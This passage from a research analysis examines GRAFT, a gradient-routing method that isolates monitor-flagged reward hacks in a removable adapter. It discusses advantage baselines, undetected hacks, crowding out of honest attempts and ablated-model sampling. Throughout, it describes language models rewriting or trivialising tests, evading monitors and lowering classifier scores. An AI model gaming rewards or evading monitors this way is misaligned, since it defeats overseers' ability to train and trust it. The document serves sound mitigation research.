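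$$-b\,\nabla_{\theta_R} P(U) = +b\,\nabla_{\theta_R} P(F)$$

to its expected update. Raising the baseline therefore pushes the retain adapter towards flagged hacks, even though it never trains on one. Discouraging everything unflagged leaves more probability for the rest.

For the forget adapter, which learns from flagged rollouts at double strength, the same calculation gives $-b\,\nabla_{\theta_F} P(F)$. A baseline that is too high therefore moves hacking from the adapter the developer deletes to the one the developer keeps.

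Ward and colleagues justify their change on the grounds that the baseline does not affect a policy gradient in expectation. This is roughly right for the full model, where the baseline's effects on the two adapters cancel if both adapters influence the model's behaviour equally. But the ablated model keeps only the effect on the retain adapter. With the baseline at the unflagged mean, the retain adapter receives no net push towards or away from unflagged rollouts as a class, and learns only which of them did better. With a lower baseline, it would learn to favour anything the monitor misses.

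### The standard deviation and lone rollouts

GRAFT computes the standard deviation over all the rewards in a group, which avoids a problem when few rollouts are unflagged. Suppose a group has seven flagged hacks that pass and one honest failure. The standard deviation of the single unflagged reward is zero, so using it would divide the hacks' advantages by $\epsilon$ and make them very large.

Keeping all the rewards in the standard deviation also strengthens the signal when honest attempts are rare. In a group of 16 with 14 flagged hacks, one honest success and one honest failure, the honest attempts get advantages of +2.07 and −2.07. They would get +1 and −1 if the standard deviation used only the unflagged rewards.

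Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, tested a closely related formula on competition mathematics. They sorted rollouts by solution strategy and moved each rollout's baseline part of the way from the whole group's mean to its own strategy's mean, while still dividing by the whole group's standard deviation. GRAFT moves the baseline all the way for unflagged rollouts.

Moving the baseline 30% of the way had a small effect. On one set of competition problems, AIME 2024, the share that Qwen3-8B-Base solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 65.6% to 66.4%. Moving the baseline the opposite way, which gives extra credit to the more successful strategies, raised the share to 69.1%. Doing this with a flawed reward would be a bad choice, because the most successful strategy is likely to be a hack.

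A mean over few rollouts is also noisy. Zhou and colleagues put the standard error at up to 0.18 for eight pass-or-fail rewards, and the same formula gives up to 0.29 for three.

Ward and colleagues point out a further complication. An unflagged rollout is part of the average it is compared with, while a flagged rollout is not. If there are $n$ unflagged rollouts, then for each of them

$$r_\tau - \mathrm{mean}_{G \setminus F}(r) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\left(r_\tau - \text{mean of the other unflagged rewards}\right)$$

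The factor is 2/3 with three unflagged rollouts, 1/2 with two, and 0 with one. A lone unflagged rollout therefore gets zero advantage, whether it succeeded or failed.

GRAFT gives a lone honest attempt zero advantage, which loses little useful signal compared with standard GRPO. If the attempt succeeds and the other 15 are hacks that also pass, standard GRPO gives it zero advantage too, because all 16 rewards are equal. If it fails while the 15 hacks pass, standard GRPO gives it an advantage of −3.87, a large push on the retain adapter against honest work, which GRAFT removes. A lone undetected hack also gets zero advantage under GRAFT.

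The factor slightly favours hacks that the monitor catches. Suppose a group contains a hack and two honest failures, and everything else in it is flagged. If the monitor catches the hack, the hack's reward is 1 above the baseline. If the monitor misses it, the hack raises the baseline to one third, so its reward is only two thirds above the baseline. The monitor's verdict therefore still somewhat influences what the full model learns, but in the opposite direction to a penalty.

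*FC-SWE* (2026), a paper on training software agents to recover from failed attempts, has a similar issue with its baseline. Its comparison group includes recovery attempts, which exist only after a failure. The standard guarantee that a baseline introduces no bias does not cover a comparison group that depends on outcomes. In GRAFT, the comparison group depends on what the monitor flags.

### The same problem with the ablated model

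If the ablated model makes the eight attempts instead, doesn't hack, and solves the problem three times, each success gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failure −0.77. The advantage per success is a little smaller than GRAFT's +1.54, but there are three successes instead of one, and all eight rollouts can train the retain adapter. The absolute values of the advantages sum to 7.7, compared with 3.1 for the honest attempts in the mixed group.

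The honest success rates are similar, three in eight and one in three. The difference comes almost entirely from how many rollouts are hacks. Changing the baseline corrects how GRAFT scores the honest attempts in a group, but it can't add more honest attempts.

### What undetected hacks do to the calculation

Undetected hacks count towards the unflagged mean. The next table starts from the mixed group of eight and replaces flagged hacks with undetected ones, keeping the total number of hacks at five. The rewards don't change, so the standard deviation stays the same.

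| Undetected hacks | Flagged hacks | Honest success | Each undetected hack | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | +1.54 | – | −0.77 |
| 1 | 4 | +1.15 | +1.15 | −1.15 |
| 2 | 3 | +0.92 | +0.92 | −1.39 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.54 |
| 5 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Each undetected hack gets the same advantage as the honest success, because GRAFT cannot distinguish the two. It also lowers the honest success's advantage. With one undetected hack, half of the positive advantage reaching the retain adapter reinforces hacking, and with three, three quarters does. When the monitor detects no hacks, the formula reduces to standard GRPO.

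A hack that the monitor misses gets the most reinforcement when few other rollouts pass, as in the example of preempted exploration. If $k$ of $K$ rollouts pass and the monitor flags none, each passing rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{(K-k)/k}$.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested whether this matters in training. They penalised hacks caught by a reliable but expensive check, which they could run on only about a third of the passing rollouts. They started from a Qwen3-4B model that hacked on about a quarter of its rollouts on LeetCode programming problems.

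Checking the groups with the fewest passes first reduced hacking to below 0.2% in all three runs. With the same penalty and budget rule, checking groups in random order left it at 36–52%. These experiments used penalties instead of routing, but they suggest that a monitor's misses do the most harm on problems the model can rarely solve honestly.

### How often a group teaches anything about honest work

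The retain adapter gets a learning signal only from groups whose unflagged rollouts differ in reward. The following illustrative calculation estimates how often that happens.

Assume that the monitor catches every hack, that each of 16 rollouts is independently a hack with probability $h$, and that an honest attempt succeeds with probability $s = 0.3$. The group then needs at least one honest success and at least one honest failure. The probability of having both is

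$$1 - \left[1-(1-h)s\right]^{16} - \left[1-(1-h)(1-s)\right]^{16} + h^{16}$$

The first bracket gives the probability of no honest success, and the second gives the probability of no honest failure. A group of only hacks meets both conditions, so the formula subtracts its probability twice, and the last term adds it back once.

| Hack rate $h$ | Average honest attempts per group | Groups with a signal for the retain adapter |
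|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 92% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.5% |

The signal weakens little until hacking becomes very common, then falls quickly. At low hack rates, almost every group contains both outcomes and would still do so with somewhat fewer honest attempts. At high rates, each outcome is rare and a useful group needs both, so halving the share of honest attempts reduces the number of useful groups by much more than half.

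On Countdown-Code, the full model used trivial tests on at most 38% of rollouts. If honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, about the base model's solve rate without the editable files, then by the formula 99% of groups have a learning signal. The shortage of honest attempts would hardly have mattered there, so GRAFT's good results on that task are weak evidence of what would happen at a hack rate of 95%.

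In the Qwen3-8B experiments, the full model's rollouts form 64 groups per round. With the illustration's 30% success rate, about 17 of those groups would provide a signal at a hack rate of 0.9, but only about one group every three rounds would at 0.99. The anchor updates add four groups per round, and at the higher hack rate the retain adapter would probably learn more from them than from the target task.

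Groups without a signal also reduce the gradient from groups that have one. *Selective Rollout* (2026) explains that the loss is averaged over all rollouts in the batch, including those with zero advantage. If half the rollouts have zero advantage, the gradient is half as large as it would be without them. GRAFT also divides the loss by the total number of rollouts.

Larger groups help somewhat. With 32 rollouts per group, as in the toy environments, the formula gives 56% at a hack rate of 0.9 and 1.8% at 0.99. But the same number of rollouts then forms half as many groups, which offsets much of the gain.

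The assumptions are fairly generous. Real prompts vary in difficulty, and a prompt that the model always or never solves honestly provides no honest signal at any hack rate. An imperfect monitor would make the percentages look misleadingly better, because an undetected hack alongside an honest failure produces a signal that favours hacking. The next section covers experiments in which the honest signal disappeared.

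### Hacks that replace honest work and hacks added to it

The calculations so far assume that a hack replaces an honest solution. In the toy sorting task, for example, the model can't both copy the list unsorted and sort it. Ward and colleagues describe this task as the environment where hacking and the honest task compete most directly. Countdown-Code is similar in practice, because a correct expression adds nothing to the reward once the test is trivial.

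In other environments, the model can add a hack to a correct answer. "A banana is actually yellow" gives the right colour but also includes "actually", a filler word that earns the bonus. The monitor flags the whole rollout, so the correct answer trains only the forget adapter, and deleting that adapter removes whatever the model learned from that answer. Ward and colleagues note that deletion may also remove some honest skill learned from unflagged rollouts, if useful features develop in the forget adapter.

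Additive hacks also change how honest answers compare with the rest of the group. Suppose all eight answers to the banana question are correct. Seven use "actually" and get a reward of 1.1, while the plain one gets 1.0. Standard GRPO gives the plain answer an advantage of −2.65, which strongly discourages the behaviour the developer wants. With GRAFT, the plain answer is the only unflagged rollout, so its advantage is zero.

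Now suppose five answers use "actually", one uses the undetected "indeed", and two are plain. GRAFT gives the answer with "indeed" +1.54 and each plain answer −0.77. The bonus is only 0.1, but that is the largest difference between rewards in this group, so dividing by the standard deviation turns it into a full-sized advantage. An undetected hack that replaces honest work gets the same advantage as an honest success. A hack added to a correct answer gets a larger one, and training then pushes the retain adapter away from plain answers.

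GRAFT still suppressed undetected hacks in the toy environment this example comes from. Because the advantages there favoured hacking, the explanation must involve how strongly the updates changed the retain adapter, as with inoculation or absorption.

The programming environment in Li and colleagues has a third arrangement, in which the model can define its own test function and the grader then runs it. A response that does this and also contains a correct solution earns the same reward as a correct solution alone. In the run without any checks, 98% of responses defined their own tests by the last ten steps. About 37% of all responses were correct, and all of these also defined their own tests.

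This would be a problem for GRAFT. A monitor that flagged every response with its own test function would leave the retain adapter no honest successes to learn from, even though the model was solving more than a third of the problems. A monitor that flagged only the incorrect responses would preserve those successes, but the retain adapter would then learn to rewrite the tests as well as solve the problem. Tolerating such attempts can let them persist. Li and colleagues checked every passing response and gave each hack the same reward as an ordinary failure, with no extra penalty for the attempt, and between 2% and 43% of responses still defined their own tests near the end of three runs.

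### Changing the advantages directly

A developer could also skip the removable module and use the monitor to lower the advantages of suspected hacks. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) does this with a method called Advantage Modification, which looks for hacking in the model's internal activations instead of its text.

They first wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations, one describing a shortcut and the other honest effort. The average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut" direction. During training, they measure how far each rollout's activations point in that direction and convert the result to a score $z$, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average. The more successful of their two versions changes the reward to

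$$r' = \begin{cases} r\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr) & \text{if } z > 0 \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which lies between 0.5 and 1 for positive $z$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The other version subtracts $\alpha z$ from the reward when $z$ is positive. Both apply the change before computing the group's mean and standard deviation, so it affects the advantage of every rollout in the group.

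The method presumably uses activations from the rollouts themselves, as the paper's earlier analysis does. The paper describes them as coming from the last token of the prompt, but this appears to be a mistake, because every rollout in a group would then get the same score and therefore no penalty.

Wu and Tang tested the method on programming problems where the model could rewrite the test function. Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of test problems after ordinary training and 24.9% after training with the method. A penalty based on another language model's judgement was almost as effective, leaving a hack rate of 31.6%. The method also raised Phi-4-mini's solve rate, measured without access to the tests, from 1.2% to 12.0%, compared with 15.2% for a model that never had access during training. For Qwen3-8B, the method reduced hacking from 75.2% to 16.0%.

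The strength of the penalty mattered a great deal. With $\alpha = 1$, a suspected hack keeps up to half of its reward, and Phi-4-mini still hacked 84% of the time. With $\alpha = 2$, which Wu and Tang used for the main results, the formula makes the reward negative. This fits a proof by Li and colleagues that, in groups where every pass is a hack, a caught hack has a positive advantage until its reward falls to that of a failure. Training discourages the hack only when its reward is below that point.

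The first group of eight shows how the method differs from GRAFT. Suppose the five detectable hacks all have the same high shortcut score and the other three rollouts all have the same low one. With $\alpha = 2$, each hack gets an advantage of −0.59, the honest success +2.48, and each honest failure +0.24. The method reinforces the honest success more strongly than GRAFT does, and it also slightly reinforces the honest failures because they did not hack.

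If one of the five hacks has a low shortcut score instead, Advantage Modification gives it +1.64, the same as the honest success, and gives the other four −0.81. The undetected hack is then the only hack that training reinforces. In the same group, GRAFT gives both the undetected hack and the flagged hacks +1.15, so training puts little pressure on the full model to switch from one kind to the other.

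Wu and Tang's experiments don't test this risk, because rewriting the test function is the only hack available and the shortcut score separates it well from honest work. Their formula also uses a score relative to the group, so if all the rollouts are hacks, those with below-average scores keep their full reward. This may account for some of the hacking that remained.

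## When hacks crowd out honest attempts

Under GRAFT, the ablated model can learn honest behaviour on the target task only from the full model's honest attempts, and training can make those attempts rarer. As long as honest attempts get less reward than hacks, they make up a smaller share of each new batch, and the model gets less practice at the skill that would have raised their reward. In one toy environment, honest attempts disappeared.

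### A sorting task without a cue

In the standard version of the toy sorting environment, copying the list unsorted earns extra reward on half the prompts. The other half are unhackable and end with an instruction to reply with only the sorted list, separated by single spaces. A model can learn to sort when it sees this instruction and copy when it doesn't.

Ward and colleagues also built a modified version without the instruction. The only remaining clue is that unhackable lists begin with their largest number. The model attempted the hack on every kind of prompt and never learned to sort.

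The reward rules help explain why. An output earns credit for each number in its correct sorted position. On hackable prompts, it also earns credit for each number left in its original position, minus the number that a perfect sort would also leave in place. The table applies these rules to two lists of five numbers.

| Output | Hackable list: 5 2 9 1 8 | Unhackable list: 9 5 1 8 2 |
|---|---|---|
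| Correct sort: 1 2 5 8 9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Poor sort: 1 2 8 9 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Copy of the list | 1.0 | 0.2 |

A correct sort never earns less than a copy, but a small model starts out sorting badly. A poor sort earns 0.6 less than a copy on the first list and only 0.2 more on the second. If the model treats the two lists alike, training pushes it towards copying overall. Once every attempt in a group is a copy, the group provides no training signal. A sorted list would still earn more than the copies on an unhackable prompt, but by then the model no longer produces sorted lists.

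Routing could not help because it takes effect only after the full model has made its attempts. Keeping the update from a copy out of the retain adapter does not add a sorted list to the batch. GRAFT also does not change the rewards, so copying earns the same reward as it would without it.

A reward penalty did slightly better on sorting because it changes what the full model tries. A flagged copy now gets less reward than a poor sort, so sorting is the better-rewarded choice on more of the prompts. The improvement was probably small because the monitor misses copies with commas between the numbers, which keep their full reward. Ward and colleagues point out that a strong enough monitor would solve the problem by removing all reward for hacking, but a developer with a monitor that good would have little need for routing.

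The experiment shows that sampling from the full model can leave the retain adapter with too few honest attempts. It is weaker evidence that sampling from the ablated model would have fixed this. In the toy environments, the ablated model already generates 128 of the 640 rollouts in each step, with a penalty on flagged hacks. Ward and colleagues describe no change to this for the modified task, so presumably a fifth of the rollouts came from the ablated model and the sorting still did not recover.

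### The collapsed runs on Countdown-Code

Something similar may have happened to a much larger model on Countdown-Code, where two of the three runs without intervention collapsed. The average solve rate fell far below the base model's even on the version where hacking is impossible, so a preference for hacking can't explain the fall. The models had become worse at the arithmetic or at producing usable answers.

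It is less clear that hacking was the cause. These runs used three times GRAFT's learning rate, and too high a rate can ruin a model by itself. But the penalised runs used the same rate and kept their programming ability. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that none of these runs trained on, the penalised models solved 70.7%, compared with 60.5% for the base model and 44.6% for the models trained without intervention. The last figure partly reflects hacking rather than lost skill, because models could edit the tests, and those trained without intervention replaced them with trivial ones on 26% of attempts.

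GRAFT's full model, which used trivial tests on at most 38% of rollouts, kept making honest attempts. Routing does not seem to be the reason, because the version without routing reached the same solve rate. Both versions used the lower learning rate and, presumably, anchor updates, either of which could have slowed the spread of hacking enough for honest attempts to last through the 200 training steps.

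### Closing the loophole on half the prompts

Ward and colleagues also ran Countdown-Code with the loophole closed on half the prompts. The instructions for those prompts state that the grader checks only the expression and ignores any changes to the test file. The full model could hack on the other half, but still had to do arithmetic on the prompts where the loophole was closed.

When half the prompts were not hackable, every method reached roughly the same solve rate on the clean task, with the same settings as before. The learning rate that accompanied collapse when all prompts were hackable did no comparable damage here. This is the best evidence that a lack of practice at solving tasks honestly contributed to the collapse.

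With half the prompts unhackable, roughly 512 of the full model's rollouts in each round can earn the reward only through honest work, however common hacking becomes on the other prompts. That is eight times the number of anchor rollouts, which come from a different task.

Inoculation prompting gained the most relative to GRAFT. It had trailed GRAFT when every prompt was hackable, but here it matched GRAFT on both solve rate and hacking. GRAFT still led to less hacking than the other alternatives.

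Experiments by Khalifa and colleagues suggest why the extra practice would help inoculation prompting. Their training prompt told the models how to override the test, and the models then hacked on nearly 100% of training attempts. Removing the instruction after training almost eliminated the hacking. But true reward, which they tracked for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was low early in training and only partly recovered. When nearly every attempt is a hack, there are few honest attempts to reinforce, and adding unhackable prompts would restore some of them.

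A developer can therefore protect honest learning without changing the rollout policy by mixing in prompts where only honest attempts earn reward. This requires knowing enough about the loophole to close it on some prompts. The model must also be able to recognise which prompts are unhackable. The modified sorting task included unhackable prompts, but they did not help because the model copied on those too.

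However, making the difference obvious also helps the full model learn exactly which prompts reward hacking, so it may keep hacking on all of them. This is tolerable if deleting the forget adapter removes the behaviour, but much less so if the developer plans to deploy the full model.

### Honest solutions lost during training

Khalifa and colleagues tracked the true reward while their models learned to hack. The true reward levelled off when hacking began in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which they call unlearning. They conclude that hacking competes with honest reasoning and displaces it.

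Their measurement can't distinguish lost skill from skill that the model no longer uses. They counted true reward on prompts where hacking was possible, so a model that submits a trivial test with a blank expression scores zero even if it could have found the answer. The distinction matters less for exploration, because an honest solution that the model never submits can't be reinforced.

One of their examples shows how a hack can start as a fallback. Asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tries several combinations, gives up, rewrites the test to return true and leaves the expression empty. The rollout includes some honest searching, but its reward comes from the rewritten test. Training then reinforces the whole rollout, including the decision to give up.

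Some honest attempts may continue for longer than a standard evaluation suggests. The same model hacked on 96.3% of problems when it always chose the most probable next token, but on 85.0% when it sampled more randomly at a temperature of 1. At the lower rate, a group of 16 would contain two or three attempts without hacks on average, though those attempts might not succeed.

A loophole puts honest attempts at risk only if the model finds it. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward rose to about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tested. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked even after fine-tuning on the data with the hacks left in.

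Penalties also let the true reward recover in these experiments, where the detector caught every hack. A hack received a reward of $1-p$ for a penalty of $p$, an honest success received 1 and a failure received 0. An honest attempt therefore had a higher expected reward than a hack when its success rate exceeded $1-p$. This threshold was 75% for the smallest penalty tested and 25% for the largest, which fits the finding that larger penalties suppressed hacking more effectively.

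*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a related result on Countdown-Code, where a model trained on the flawed reward alone quickly learned the exploit. Adding a learned reward that favours outputs resembling demonstrations brought task accuracy close to that of a model trained on the true reward, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks. Like a penalty, the learned reward keeps honest attempts in the batch by raising their reward relative to hacks.

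The pattern also appears outside programming. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning to separate hacking that training creates from weaknesses the model already had. In a two-billion-parameter model, reward rose throughout training while correctness fell, and the hack rate reached 42.6%.

### Easier problems delay hacking

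*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tests the effect of task difficulty most directly. In its programming environment, code that compiles earns a reward of 0.5, and passing the tests earns another 3.0. The model can get the full 3.5 by replacing the test function. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on three sets of 992 problems, with starting success rates of 20%, 38% and 49%.

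If the code compiles, an honest attempt initially gets an average reward of about 1.1 on the hardest set and 2.0 on the easiest. Hacking gets a higher reward on both, but the gap is smaller on the easiest set, where honest attempts also succeed more often. Without a monitor, all the runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier problems. Doubling the length of the easy runs made little difference, so the easier problems did not merely delay hacking.

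The models also solved about 4 percentage points more of a shared test set after training on the easiest problems than after training on the hardest, even though the comparison included runs that learned to hack. Regular honest successes probably helped preserve the skill.

Strong penalties can also crowd out honest attempts. When the penalty was proportional to a classifier's score on the model's activations and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. Those models had learned to lower the classifier's score instead of solving problems. A penalty therefore protects exploration only while solving problems honestly is still the best way to earn reward.

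### Stalled learning without any hacking

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same shortage when problems are too hard. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a hard problem as one where even 512 attempts are unlikely to include a success. A group of attempts of normal size on such a problem contains only failures, so training uses a lot of compute and the model learns nothing.

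Changing how the advantage is calculated does not remove this limit. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method that gives more weight to hard prompts, which leaves fewer prompts with no correct rollouts. But a prompt with no correct rollouts still contributes nothing under this method, GRPO or two other common methods. GRAFT's modified baseline has the same limit.

*I-SDPO* (2026) puts the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains no success at 0.33% when the success rate is 30%, and at 18.5% when it is 10%. Hacking can lower the rate of honest successes by this much. If a model would solve a problem on 30% of honest attempts but hacks two-thirds of the time, only 10% of its rollouts are honest successes.

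Learning suffers even before successes disappear. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that updates become noisy when there are few successes. The part of the update estimated from successes has a variance inversely proportional to their number, so the variance is eight times as large with one success as with eight. With a single honest success in a group, the model learns the quirks of that solution along with whatever made it work.

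The shortage is common. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), Zhang, Han and colleagues found that more than 35% of problems had no correct rollout during training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Across checkpoints from two versions of GRPO, the share of such problems had a correlation of −0.86 with relative test performance. This doesn't show that the shortage caused the poor performance, since a weaker model also fails more often. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard set of problems within 16 attempts each.

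Hacking makes the shortage harder to notice. On an ordinary hard problem, the reward is zero and the developer can respond. Zhang and colleagues generate extra attempts for problems with no successes, and Setlur and colleagues supply the beginning of a correct solution. A group full of hacks has a high reward, so a method that targets failed groups would skip the problem. The developer would have to count only unflagged successes, and undetected hacks would still inflate that count.

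Hacking can also keep the model from practising on problems it could solve. When training stalls without hacking, the model can still practise on easier problems, and improving on those may eventually let it solve harder ones. But a model that copies every list gets no practice even on short lists.

### Conditions that predict starvation

Starvation is most likely when the model can't tell hackable prompts from the others. This condition has the most direct test, because the two versions of the sorting task differ mainly in the cue. But the sentence that Ward and colleagues removed was also an instruction to sort, so removing it may have directly reduced honest attempts. The test also used only one toy task and a very small model.

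A hack that is much easier than the task should add to the risk, since honest attempts then fail often while the hack reliably earns reward. The programming experiments varied the difficulty of the honest task, and their results support this. However, they measured how often hacking took over and did not use a removable module, so applying the results to a starved retain adapter is an inference. Ward and colleagues say that, of their six toy environments, sorting has the largest gap in difficulty between task and hack, but they did not vary that gap by itself.

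It is also an inference that hacks crowd out honest attempts only when a response can't contain both. Ward and colleagues argue that in this case a model can settle into hacking because partial progress on the task earns less reward than the hack. Nobody seems to have compared exclusive and additive hacks on the same task. An additive hack, which can appear alongside an honest solution, would at least keep correct answers in the rollouts, even if the monitor flags them.

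Even together, these conditions do not guarantee starvation. In the main Countdown-Code experiment, a trivial test is easier than the arithmetic and in practice replaces it, and every prompt in the target task is hackable. GRAFT's full model still made enough honest attempts for the ablated model to improve by 19 points. How fast hacking spreads must matter too, and a longer run or a higher learning rate might have ended differently.

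## Sampling from the ablated model

The ablated model generates rollouts without the adapter that has learned to hack, so more of them should be honest. Sampling from it also trains the version that users will get on its own outputs. But a developer who samples from and updates only the ablated model no longer has a working removable module, just ordinary filtering or an ordinary reward penalty. GRAFT therefore takes only a small share of its rollouts from the ablated model, mostly on tasks where the reward is more trustworthy.

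### Practice in the deployed configuration

The policy gradient for the ablated model's reward requires both rollouts and probabilities from the ablated model. GRAFT's main steps instead follow the gradient for the full model. They help the ablated model only if what the retain adapter learns still works without the forget adapter.

Training on the full model's rollouts may not prepare the ablated model to work alone, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token becomes context for the next. Suppose a model working on an arithmetic problem has tried three combinations and none reaches the target. The full model may rewrite the test and finish. If the monitor flags that rollout, only the forget adapter is trained on it. Once that adapter is deleted, the ablated model can reach the same point and has to keep searching, which it has rarely practised. If the ablated model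 had generated rollouts during training, some would have included these longer searches, and training could have reinforced the successful ones.

Cloud and colleagues describe the general problem as distribution shift. Suppose module A governs a network's behaviour in some situations and module B governs it in the rest. If we delete B, A also governs behaviour in situations it never handled during training, and we have no particular reason to expect it to handle them well.

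Their virology experiment shows how large the damage can be. They trained a 0.7-billion-parameter language model and routed virology terms into a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, because the rest of the network had come to depend on them for much more than virology. After only 32 steps of further training on web text, followed by a brief attempt to reteach virology from two documents, the loss on web text was only 0.03 above its original level, while the loss on virology was still 0.18 above.

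A developer can't always repair a model this way. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, the processing a network needs to do something, from a disposition, the processing that determines whether it does it. For example, a network uses a capability to work out the shortest path to a red tile, and its disposition determines whether it takes that path or the one to a blue tile. If the deleted module held the capability, further training is fairly safe. If it held only the disposition, the network can still do the unwanted thing, and further training may restore the disposition. They conclude that the developer should either delete the module and stop, or continue training only on something like high-quality labelled data.

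Reward hacking in GRAFT is closer to a disposition than a capability, because the frozen model can still write a trivial test without the forget adapter. The distribution-shift argument therefore supports letting the ablated model practise, but also choosing its tasks carefully.

### The gridworld

The gridworld in Cloud and colleagues shows how a policy can behave after ablation when it has had no practice acting in that state. Each episode places an agent, a diamond and a ghost at random on a five-by-five grid, and ends when the agent reaches the diamond or the ghost, or after 32 moves. The developer wants the agent to go to the diamond. The diamond's square and the ghost's square are each under oversight with probability $p$, and the supervisor can tell which of the two the agent reached only if that square was under oversight. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it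 could learn to avoid the ghost only when the supervisor can identify it.

The policy has one expert network for diamonds, one for ghosts, and a gate that sets how much each contributes. Reaching either goal earns a reward of 1. When the supervisor can identify the goal, the gate also learns to favour the matching expert. The full gated policy generates every training episode. After 20,000 training steps, the experimenters fix the gate so that only the diamond expert is active, and test this policy without further training.

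They compared this with policies that had a single expert and no gate. These are the same kind of network as the ablated policy, and they generated their own episodes, so they resemble what a developer would get by sampling only from the ablated model:

- **Penalty.** The agent got −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any other goal. It learned to go to the ghost whenever the ghost was closer than the diamond and not under oversight.
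- **Filtering.** The agent trained only on episodes whose outcome the supervisor knew. With oversight below 40%, it never learned to take the shortest path to the diamond, however long it trained.

At 1% oversight, the routed policy already beat both alternatives. At 5%, it did about as well as they did with six times as much oversight. These comparisons use results from the end of training, when the penalised policy had had long enough to learn where the supervisor couldn't see. Stopping its training earlier would probably have narrowed the gap.

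Cloud and colleagues also trained an idealised policy, called oracle filtering, on only a random share of the episodes, but with the outcome of each one known. At 10% oversight, it needed three to four times as many steps to match the routed policy, but with enough training it finished with a return about 0.2 higher.

The gap arises because the routed policy, after ablation, behaved as if the ghost weren't there. It almost never headed for the ghost on purpose, but it walked onto the ghost if the ghost was on the shortest path to the diamond. A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for nearly all of the gap. Two different squares on the grid are 10/3 moves apart on average, so a shortest path crosses an average of 7/3 other squares. If the ghost is equally likely to be on any of the 23 remaining squares, it is on the path in about 10% of episodes. Each of those episodes ends with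 −1 instead of roughly +1, which lowers the average return by about 0.2.

During training, walking into a ghost ended the episode with full reward, so the full policy had no incentive to walk around a ghost in its path. The diamond expert therefore had few detours to learn from.

Sampling from the ablated policy would not have fixed this by itself, because walking onto the ghost would still have earned a reward of 1. The developer would also have had to penalise ghosts, which is possible only under oversight, and the penalised policy is an example of what that can produce. Sampling in the deployed configuration therefore helps only to the extent that the reward is reliable.

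The gridworld policy also learned everything from scratch. GRAFT's ablated model is a pretrained language model with an adapter, so it should behave more sensibly in unfamiliar situations.

### When only the ablated model samples

If the ablated model does all the sampling on a task with a loophole, and all the updates also go through it, the forget adapter is off throughout training and never receives a gradient. Its output weights start at zero and stay there, so the full and ablated models remain identical, and removing the adapter after training has no effect.

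The developer can still use the monitor's flags. Masking the flagged rollouts leaves

$$g_R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau \in U} \nabla_{\theta_R}\,\ell_R(\tau)$$

where $U$ is the set of unflagged rollouts, $N$ is the number of rollouts in the batch and $\ell_R$ is the loss under the ablated model. Flagged rollouts now train nothing at all, which makes this ordinary filtering. If the developer subtracts a penalty from their rewards instead, the method is GRPO with a reward penalty.

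Ward and colleagues' filtering baseline in the six toy environments therefore comes close to testing this choice directly. Much like the penalised models, the filtered models rarely used hacks the monitor could detect but often used hacks it missed. GRAFT's ablated model hacked less than both the filtered and the penalised models.

The baseline differs from a true ablated model in two ways. It apparently kept both adapters on during training and testing, which gives it 1.66 million trainable parameters instead of 0.83 million. It also had no forget adapter in the usual sense, since neither adapter specialised in flagged rollouts. These differences might affect how fast the model learns, but they shouldn't make undetected hacks less rewarding. A more serious limitation is that the experiment covers only one small model on toy tasks. On Countdown-Code, the nearest equivalent is the reward penalty,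 which led the model to a hack that the monitor misses.

The supervised experiment with Qwen3-32B also tested filtering, though it involved no sampling. Filtering removed the labelled hacking transcripts but left the unlabelled ones in the data. Filtering and training on all the data were the only two treatments that left the model hacking on more than roughly 5% of tasks when the test prompt did not ask for hacks.

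A developer might try to keep the module by sampling from the ablated model and passing the flagged rollouts to the forget adapter in a separate update, but there would probably be too few of them for the adapter to learn much about hacking. At the hack rates measured on Countdown-Code, the trained ablated model would produce about 16 hacks in a batch of 1,024, and the monitor would catch only some of those. The full model would produce up to about 390 trivial tests. A forget adapter that had learned little about hacking could neither absorb updates from undetected hacks nor make those hacks likely enough to inoculate the retain adapter. It also could not preempt them during sampling, because it would be ablated then.

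### Anchor updates as a compromise

GRAFT samples mostly from the full model and uses anchor updates to give the ablated model some training. Ward and colleagues use several kinds of anchor data in their experiments.

| Experiment | Anchor data for the ablated model | Main rollouts to anchor rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code | Medium and hard LeetCode programming problems, with no loophole | 1,024 to 64 |
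| SmolLM2 on six toy tasks | The same task, with a penalty of 2 for flagged hacks | 512 to 128 |
| SmolLM2 with alternative anchors | Only the prompts that have no loophole | Up to 16 to 1 |
| Qwen3-32B, supervised | Random unlabelled transcripts, some containing hacks | 1% of the unlabelled transcripts |

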